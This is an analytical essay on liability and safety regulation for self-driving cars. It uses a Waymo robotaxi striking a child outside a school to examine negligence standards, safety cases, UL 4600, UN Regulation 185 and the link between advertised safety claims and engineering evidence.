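The Waymo clearly outperformed an attentive human at the same speed, and it would have done much better than a human driving at the limit. But a human travelling 4 mph slower might not have hit her, and the Waymo could probably have avoided her by slowing only 2 mph. Driving 100 metres at 13 mph instead of 17 takes an extra four seconds, and this trip had no passenger to delay.

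### Four verdicts on one crash

Under the computer-driver rule, the girl's lawyer would concede that the car braked quickly but argue that it had approached too fast. Waymo could reply that the car was travelling 8 mph under the limit on a clear, dry morning. It could also say that the human driver it modelled, who was attentive and unimpaired as the proposed statute requires, did worse than the car.

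The last argument probably fails. The statute's test is the care that a human would take "in similar circumstances", which here include the school, the hour and the line of vehicles. Koopman (2026), in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects that Waymo's model measures how a driver responds once a hazard appears and leaves out whether the driver should already have slowed down. Koopman writes that a child emerging from between cars at drop-off is "not an exotic, unexpected event". A jury could reasonably find Waymo negligent, though I doubt every jury would.

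Waymo would also argue that the girl crossed carelessly in the middle of the block. American courts generally judge a child's conduct against what a careful child of the same age would do, so this argument might reduce her compensation, but probably not by much. Her injuries were minor, so the cost of proof is especially important. She could plausibly sue over the car's speed, but hardly over how Waymo trained its software.

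Abbott's test would probably produce the same result. Waymo would use its crash record to prove its general safety, and the jury would then judge the car's conduct. Koopman believes Waymo's cars have been perhaps ten times worse than humans around school buses. If they are also worse near schools, that would be an example of Abbott's white-car problem, and a good average safety record would still not excuse careless driving.

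Under Geistfeld's approach, the girl's lawyer would look at what Waymo had tested. If its tests had included many children emerging from behind cars outside schools, and the system had done well, she would probably lose. If Waymo had tested how quickly the car braked but never how it chose its speed during drop-off, she would have a good argument that the testing was inadequate.

Under a test based on fleet-wide crash rates, she would almost certainly get nothing, because Waymo reports far fewer pedestrian injuries than its human benchmark predicts. Her lawyer might want to count only children near schools, but nobody has published a rate for them. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reported that, according to federal records, this was the second time a Waymo had made contact with a child. Two cases are far too few for a useful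 comparison.

NHTSA's inquiry is closer to the computer-driver rule. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency said it would investigate whether the car had used "appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB appears to have reached a conclusion yet.

### The average driver and the professional

*Better Than Whom?* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Changing Lanes, treats the argument about Santa Monica as a disagreement over which benchmark to use. The Waymo did well compared with the average driver, but the essay argues for comparing it with professional drivers. We judge a bus driver who hits a pupil outside a school more severely than an ordinary motorist, because we expect a professional to have slowed down before any child ran out.

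The two benchmarks measure different skills. An average driver is worse than a robotaxi mainly because some drivers are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and because people react slowly. A professional driving near a school avoids situations that need a quick reaction. Koopman told Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have faster reflexes than old ones but worse safety records. A car can be far better than average without being as careful near a school as a good bus driver.

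Changing Lanes also considers objections to the professional standard. Two professionals may choose different speeds on the same street, and we seldom say in advance which is right. If every collision proves that the car should have gone slower, no company can defend itself. This objection has some force on ordinary streets but is weak here, because the school, the crossing guard and the queue were visible before the girl was.

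A stricter standard might also keep robotaxis off difficult streets or, as the British government argued, delay their benefits. This objection would be strong if the standard required a much better machine, but in Santa Monica it might have required only a lower speed for one block. Changing Lanes suggests fixed rules for places where the danger is obvious, such as school zones during drop-off, and a promise from regulators that a bad outcome elsewhere does not automatically imply fault.

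Koopman expects the public to judge robotaxis crash by crash, whatever scholars recommend. He concedes in a reply to a reader that this may not be "optimal on a purely utilitarian basis". Courts have always judged human drivers crash by crash, at least for negligence.

### What legislatures and courts have adopted

No American state appears to have enacted the computer-driver proposal, and Congress has not created the duty of care Koopman requested. Arizona treats the system as the driver for traffic offences, and the Miami verdict against Tesla rested on product liability.

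The European Union is moving towards stricter product liability. Its revised directive, which applies to products sold after December 9, 2026, expressly treats software as a product. A court may presume a defect if the victim shows that one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The European Commission also proposed making fault easier to prove in claims over AI, but abandoned that proposal in 2025.

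In Britain, the victim largely avoids this argument. Under a 2018 law, when an automated car causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer pays the injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. The girl in Santa Monica would not have had to prove that 17 mph was too fast, although the insurer might have had to later.

### Whether a promise can raise the standard

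Ordinary negligence law holds a company to reasonable care, and advertising exceptional safety does not automatically mean it owes more to everyone on the road. Several older doctrines can give a promise more legal weight, but they protect different people.

Someone who volunteers to protect others can acquire a duty to do it carefully. In 1930, a federal appeals court held a railway liable because its watchman had failed to warn a truck at a crossing. The law did not require the railway to post a watchman there, but people who knew about the practice relied on it. Suppose a robotaxi company agreed with a school to keep its cars away during drop-off, and the school stopped posting a crossing guard as a result. If the company carelessly sent a car there anyway, an injured pupil would have a good argument that the company had assumed a duty. A general slogan about safety would rarely be enough,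 because nobody gives up a particular protection because of a slogan.

**Express warranty** comes closest to turning an advertisement into a legal standard. When a seller states a fact about goods and that statement becomes part of the bargain, the goods must conform to it. If the makers of Glide promise that it "stops for every red light" and it runs one in blinding sun, a buyer has a claim even if no careful human could have seen the light. But "80% fewer crashes" describes the whole fleet, so a single crash does not breach that promise. Warranty law also mainly covers the sale of goods, so it helps car buyers more than robotaxi passengers.

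A buyer who is hurt after believing a false advertisement may also sue for **misrepresentation**. In 1932, Washington's Supreme Court let a driver sue Ford over an eye injury he suffered when a pebble broke a windshield the company had advertised as shatterproof, even though he had bought the car from a dealer and had no contract with Ford. Many courts have since allowed such claims without proof that the seller was careless. A Level 2 owner who looked away because of a specific false claim about braking could try the same argument, but would have to explain why it was reasonable to believe the advertisement over the car's on-screen warnings.

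Paying passengers may have the strongest position, and their claims do not depend on advertising. California law requires anyone who carries people for payment to use "the utmost care and diligence" for their safety. Other states have similar rules, though some now apply ordinary reasonable care. If courts treat robotaxi companies like taxi companies, as seems likely, a passenger hurt during a hurried left turn could win by proving a smaller lapse than a cyclist hurt in the same crash would need to, even though the passenger benefited from the risk. An arbitration clause could reduce that advantage.

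The cyclist probably never saw the advertisement. A warranty usually protects the buyer and sometimes the buyer's family or guests. Only some states extend it to anyone the product might injure. A misrepresentation claim is more promising in theory. Under one rule in the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, someone who carelessly gives a driver false information can be liable to a third person whom the driver endangers by relying on it. But this claim failed in the Key Largo case because Florida requires the injured people themselves to have relied on the statement.

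Bystanders can still use a company's promises as evidence of what its cars can do. Negligence law generally expects people with unusual skill or knowledge to use it, so an off-duty racing driver who could easily have avoided a pedestrian may be liable even if an average driver would have hit the pedestrian. If a company advertises that its sensors detect people in the dark, a victim's lawyer could argue that a careful driver with those sensors would have slowed down, even if an ordinary human would not have seen the victim.

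## Safety cases and what they require of driving style

Under negligence law, courts consider how carefully a car drove only after it has hurt someone. Regulators increasingly want companies to defend the car's driving in advance by writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The method comes from older dangerous industries. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people.

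### A small safety case for crosswalks

A robotaxi company that claims its car yields safely at crosswalks has to define that claim before it can support it. The claim might cover marked crosswalks without traffic lights, on city streets with speed limits up to 30 mph, by day or night, in any weather except snow. "Safely" could mean that the car never hits anyone whom a careful driver would have avoided, and never makes anyone jump out of its way.

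The company then divides the claim into smaller ones that it can test.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects people on or near the crosswalk in time to stop | Track tests and recorded drives, including children, wheelchair users and dark clothing at night | The sensors are clean |
| It recognises when it must yield | Simulated and staged crossings, including people who hesitate at the kerb | Local pedestrians behave like those in the tests |
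| It stops short of the crosswalk | Braking tests on wet and dry roads | Mechanics maintain the brakes and tyres |
| It stays stopped until it can safely move off | Simulations of people who turn back or have a child following them | People turn back no faster than in the simulations |
| It still stops if a part fails | Tests in which engineers disable sensors and computers | Independent parts do not fail together |

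The company must also argue that its sub-claims are enough to show the car is safe. These five aren't, because none of them covers a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van, whom the sensors can't detect until the last moment. The company needs another sub-claim, that the car slows down when something blocks its view of the crosswalk. Without it, the car could pass every test in the table and still approach too fast, as critics say the Waymo in Santa Monica did.

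### Changing the software to move off sooner

Passengers complain that the car dawdles, so the company changes one software setting to make the car wait until a pedestrian is 3 feet clear of its path instead of 12. At a walking speed of 4 feet per second, this saves a little over two seconds per stop.

Suppose a child walks clear and the car starts to move. One second later the child turns and runs back for a dropped toy at 10 feet per second. The car has been accelerating gently, at 5 feet per second squared, and can brake at 23 feet per second squared (the 7 metres per second squared used in earlier examples).

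| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the child to run back into the car's path | 1.6 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Longest delay before braking that still lets the car stop first | 1.1 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

If the company's tests showed that the car always starts braking within half a second, that response time left plenty of margin with the old software. The same test results are now evidence against the new software, because the car would still be moving at about 2 mph when the child reached its path. A bump at that speed would rarely cause serious injury, though a small child could fall in front of a wheel.

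The company can keep its evidence about stopping short of the crosswalk, since the brakes haven't changed. It must make a new argument for the sub-claim about moving off again. It must also revisit the sub-claim about failures, because a fault that slows the car's reaction by 0.3 seconds is no longer harmless here. It needs new detection tests too, because the car must now track someone 3 feet from its side as it pulls away.

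The evidence about recognising when to yield remains valid only if the company can show that the update did not change that part of the software. Showing this can be difficult. Waymo's August 2025 release changed how its software predicted other road users' intentions, and some cars then failed to stay stopped for school buses. It is harder still when a single neural network does the whole driving task, because retraining it to move off sooner might change anything else it does. Japan has proposed that UN regulators consider special requirements for such systems, citing their "black-box nature", according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle rules.

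### UL 4600

The best-known standard for this kind of argument is UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020. Philip Koopman was its main author. The standard is voluntary. It lists many hazards and common mistakes that a safety case should address, and a company that leaves out an item generally has to explain why that item does not apply. It sets no minimum gap, top speed or acceptable number of deaths.

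UL 4600 also calls for an independent assessor, who may work for the same company if sufficiently separate from the developers. Once the cars are on the road, it calls for the company to keep measuring whether its assumptions were right.

A company could therefore conform to UL 4600 whether its cars turn left into six-second gaps in traffic or wait for eight-second gaps, as long as it could defend its choice. But under the standard, an engineer could not change eight seconds to six because of passenger ratings without recording why the shorter gap was thought to be safe.

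### The United Nations regulation

On June 24, 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted rules that make approval of automated driving systems depend on a safety case, according to Gardner's *UN Automated Driving Regulation* (2026). The rules cover Level 3 and above, so they do not apply to Tesla's supervised system.

The UN rules on automated driving systems come in two versions because countries have signed different treaties. Regulation 185 binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. The EU, Japan and South Korea use this system. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026) describes this second version as a non-binding template that each country decides whether to adopt.

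Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month, but the formal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on July 30 gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around January 30, 2027. In the EU, a regulation published on EUR-Lex already requires makers of fully automated vehicles to document that their systems are free of unreasonable safety risks.

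A company seeking approval under Regulation 185 will have to submit a safety case, have an audited safety management system, and, after approval, monitor its cars and report safety problems to the authorities. A safety management system is a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the driving system's life. Uber had no formal safety plan when its test car killed Elaine Herzberg. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports a drafting group co-chair's explanation that the drafts relied more on these three requirements than on strict tests with pass marks.

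The regulation's benchmark resembles Britain's. In its June consultation, CCAV quotes the regulation as requiring safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". Under the guidance proposed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, each company could explain how it interprets that phrase, and no approach would be presumed better than another. A company could compare its cars with a model of a human driver, as Waymo did after the Santa Monica collision, or list what careful drivers do and test for each behaviour.

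That choice could determine how a car behaves at the crosswalk. A model of how quickly an attentive driver brakes doesn't cover how long such a driver waits before moving off. A company that used only the model might never have to justify cars that move off too soon, so a good assessor would insist on the list of behaviours as well.

American carmakers dislike the benchmark for a different reason. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), filed comments on the January draft in February. It supported adopting the global rules but complained that "competent and careful" lacks objective measurement criteria. It also said the requirement that the car's driving "shall not cause collisions" was unachievable. And it argued that a federal standard could not simply require cars to obey traffic laws, because these vary between states and often call for judgement.

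The association wants measurable targets for particular situations instead. At a crosswalk, the target might be how far a pedestrian must be from the car's path before the car may move. Engineers would find this far more useful than a phrase about careful drivers. But any single distance would be too short outside a primary school and too long on an empty street, so the company would still need an argument for the cases the number didn't fit.

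### American bills and California's permits

No federal rule in the United States requires a safety case. The country has signed the treaty behind the UN's non-binding version of such a rule, and NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that each signatory is expected either to start adopting the rules into national law or to give written reasons why it can't. So far NHTSA has only begun work on new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases. It is taking comments until July 31, 2027.

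U.S. Congress' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, a bill, would give NHTSA new authority over automated cars. It would mainly require manufacturers to develop a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Manufacturers would need a safety case for each version of their system before selling it, and the government would have to issue detailed rules by September 30, 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*.

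A safety case may be available without anyone reading it. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told a hearing that the draft did not require companies to submit their safety cases routinely, Smart Cities Dive reported. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so under that draft a regulator might not read a company's safety case until after a crash. The company would still have had to write it and could not easily change its account later, but nobody would have challenged the argument before the crash, when doing so could have prevented harm.

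U.S. Congress' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026) would replace the bill's entire text. In June, Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) still described the federal bills on automated vehicles as proposals, and Congress does not appear to have passed one since.

California can act sooner because it issues permits. In April 2025, its DMV proposed requiring companies to submit a safety case when they apply to run cars without a human driver. The revised rules it adopted in 2026 appear to keep that requirement. It is unclear whether the DMV has enough engineers to find the flaws in a safety case.

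### Why road miles cannot justify a new release

A company would have to drive its cars for too long to show from data on deaths alone that they are safe, so it still needs to argue for their safety.

A fleet that averages r deaths per mile has a probability of e^(−rm) of driving m miles without one. To show with 95% confidence that its fleet's death rate is below r, a company needs to drive enough miles without a death that this probability falls to 5%. Solving e^(−rm) = 0.05 gives m ≈ 3/r. American roads had 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles in 2023, so showing that a fleet's rate is below that would take about 238 million miles without a death.

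If one person dies, the requirement rises to about 376 million miles, and if two die, to 500 million. A fleet twice as safe as the target would have only a 22% chance of driving the first 238 million miles without a death, so a good system would probably fail on the first attempt.

At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need almost 14 months to drive 238 million miles, with no software changes during that time. It has already driven more than that in total, but with many versions of the software. Koopman and Widen point out that miles are hard to add up across upgrades, and that a single bad update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company could withdraw it. Miles driven with the old software are good evidence about the new software only if the company can show, by argument rather than more driving, that the change made no difference to safety.

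Injury crashes are more common than deaths, but still too rare for a quick test of the crosswalk change. At that pace, based on Waymo's figures through 2025, its cars would have a crash that injures a pedestrian about every eight or nine weeks. If a new release doubled the rate, it could take years to be sure that the increase wasn't chance.

Under Regulation 185, a company must show that its tests reasonably cover the situations its cars will meet, including rare ones. Assessors will consider its simulations, track tests and road tests together. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, published by Foretellix, which sells software for this kind of testing, quotes the relevant paragraphs. Foretellix adds that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation, but none of the paragraphs it quotes excludes them. Road miles are still useful because real streets contain things that nobody thought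 to simulate.

### Several requirements at once

Koopman and Widen argue that an automated car is acceptably safe only if it meets six requirements at the same time. A very good result on one can't make up for failing another, so even a perfect record on deaths would not be enough by itself.

| Requirement | The car that moves off sooner |
|---|---|
| At least as safe overall as human drivers in comparable conditions | Probably passes, since good sensors and constant attention outweigh a small added risk |
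| No shifting of risk onto vulnerable people | Doubtful, because passengers save time and pedestrians bear the risk |
| No negligent driving | Depends on whether a careful driver would have waited |
| Conformity with industry safety standards | Fails until the company has updated its safety case |
| No particular feature that regulators would find unreasonably dangerous | Uncertain; NHTSA made Tesla remove rolling stops although nobody had reported a crash |
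| Ethical and fair outcomes | Doubtful if most of the people it startles are children or old |

Koopman and Widen have a good reason for their requirement about industry standards. In its first years, a service drives too few miles for anyone to measure its death rate. Any claim that it will save lives is therefore a prediction, and sound engineering is the main reason to believe it.

The hardest question is what to do when the requirements conflict. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who suggested that a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians "may not be acceptable", even though it saves 900 lives overall. They also cite a paper by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves that is associated with the opposite view, that society should allow automated cars as soon as they are 10% safer than human drivers.

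Kalra and Groves would have the better argument if those were the only two choices, but a company can usually fix the harm and keep most of the benefit. The robotaxi doesn't need to move off early to save its passengers' lives, and waiting would delay them by about two seconds. Koopman and Widen's requirements are more convincing in cases like this one, where a company could easily remove the extra risk and has chosen not to, than in cases where nobody yet knows how to remove it and people are dying in ordinary cars in the meantime.

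### Companies that judge their own work

A safety case is open to bias because its author wants to sell the product. An engineer trying to show that the car is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence, and may stop once the document seems complete.

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. BAE Systems had written it, an independent adviser had approved it, and many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. A robotaxi company with hundreds of millions of safe miles could easily make the same assumption.

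Independent assessment is the usual safeguard against a weak safety case, and it helps, but the Nimrod aircraft's flawed safety case had an independent adviser too. The assessor needs enough skill to find a missing sub-claim and enough freedom to say no to the company. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that outside testers may be unable to assess an automated car across the full range of real-world situations, and that a review of a company's procedures depends heavily on who does it. These criticisms are fair, but a company's review of its own procedures also depends on who does it.

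Regulation 185 also relies on the first authority to assess a car properly. Countries that apply the regulation recognise one another's approvals, so a company could choose a lenient authority and then sell its cars widely. When Tesla sought its European exemption, other governments could refuse to accept the Dutch approval, and their objections led to the cut in its speed margin. During the drafting of the regulation, Switzerland asked whether the rules on assessors' competence would also apply to authorities that receive an approval from abroad. Britain's representative replied that they would apply only to the authority that grants it. Countries can still add their own checks, as Britain will with its authorisation process.

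### Measurements after the cars are on the road

Measurements from real driving guard better against wishful thinking because they can prove an assumption wrong. Suppose the crosswalk case assumes that one pedestrian in 10,000 turns back as the car moves off. A fleet of 4,500 robotaxis, each stopping at 20 crosswalks a day, should then record about nine such people daily. If it records 30, the company learns within a day that its assumption is wrong, without waiting for a collision.

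Regulators call such measurements safety performance indicators. Some count harm, such as crashes and injuries, and others count events that often come before harm, such as near misses. GlobalAutoRegs notes that the European Commission has presented research that tested some of the second kind on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, which means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision, which also accounts for how fast the gap is closing, scored 0.832.

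Those are good scores, but distance to the vehicle ahead doesn't help at a crosswalk. The company would need its own indicators, such as how often the car brakes within two seconds of moving off, or how often a pedestrian speeds up or steps back. It should also decide in advance what level would make it restore the old setting, because otherwise it will be tempted to explain away a bad month.

Mandatory reports would probably miss most driving that startles or endangers people without hurting them. The draft UN rules defined reportable events partly by whether someone needed medical attention or a vehicle needed towing, and startling someone rarely leads to either. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation thinks those thresholds are too low because they could cover someone who goes to a pharmacy for a bandage. The Alliance is right that trivial reports can bury important ones, but if regulators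 raise the thresholds, they have more reason to ask for indicators of risky driving that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

### Secrecy and cost

Companies rarely publish their safety cases, which contain software details that would interest competitors and a frank list of risks that would interest injury lawyers. A company that expects its safety case to be used in court may write a vaguer one, which is less useful to its own engineers.

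A few companies have published parts of their safety cases. In 2021, the self-driving truck company Aurora released an outline that divides its main safety claim into smaller ones, much like the crosswalk table. In 2023, Waymo's safety researchers published a paper on how the company builds its safety case and judges whether the evidence is credible. They later published criteria for approving each new software release. These documents are useful, and the release criteria address the right problem because new software changes how the cars drive.

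Waymo has published its method but not its completed safety case. An outsider can learn how the company decides whether a release is safe, but not how long its cars wait for a pedestrian or what evidence persuaded the company that this was long enough. Companies could publish their claims, assumptions and indicators while keeping code and test recordings confidential. A pedestrians' group could then object, for example, that the assumed walking speed was too fast for old people.

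Cost is a more serious problem for small developers than for Waymo. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the draft UN rules cover even the qualifications of staff who run simulations, and that they do not clearly define how much testing is enough. International rules should save some money because a company can prepare one safety case for many countries. A well-organised case also limits the work after an update, since the company reviews only the parts that the change affects.

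Every update will take work to justify, whether it is an improvement or a risky change. Waymo needed to fix its school-bus software quickly, and a month of extra paperwork would have left the faulty version on the road. Regulators could sensibly let a company make its cars drive more cautiously at once and complete the safety case afterwards, while requiring the safety case first for changes that make the cars drive more assertively. Some changes would be hard to classify. For example, braking more readily seems cautious, but the car may be hit from behind.

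### Whether advertisements must match the safety case

No rule seems to require that a company's public safety claims match its safety case, so a company could write a careful safety case full of limits and assumptions and then run an advertisement that mentions none of them.

Other laws come close to linking safety cases with marketing claims. The Federal Trade Commission expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them, and a safety case might supply that basis or show that the company had none. The California DMV can suspend a company's permit for misrepresenting safety information, as it did with Cruise, though that dispute was about what Cruise told officials, not its advertisements. Britain makes it an offence to give the government false safety information when seeking authorisation, but its new marketing offences cover claims about whether a car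 can drive itself, not how safely it does so.

A company's advertising and its safety case can differ without either being false. An advertised crash rate describes past software, while a safety case has to justify the next release. The two may also use different comparisons. Koopman and Widen cite a study by Goodall of early users of an automation feature, who had an estimated 11% more crashes with the feature on than with it off. Their cars were still much safer than the average American car, which lacked comparable safety equipment. A company could truthfully advertise such a car as safer than average, but a proper safety case would have to account for the estimated increase in crashes with the feature on.

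For cars that sometimes need a human, an advertisement can also make the safety case wrong. Suppose the safety case for a Level 3 car assumes that the person in the driver's seat will take over within ten seconds of a warning. If the company then advertises the car with a picture of someone asleep at the wheel, more customers will sleep and fewer will respond in time. The company ought to argue that part of the case again, as it would after a software update. An assessor who never sees the advertisement would have no reason to ask for this.

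Regulators could require a company to list its advertised safety claims in the safety case and identify the evidence for each. This would add little work, since the company should already have that evidence. It would reveal when a company advertises a figure like "80% fewer crashes" that its own engineers do not rely on. It would be less effective against slogans like "it sees the gap and goes", which contain no numbers, and companies might respond by advertising fewer figures and more slogans.
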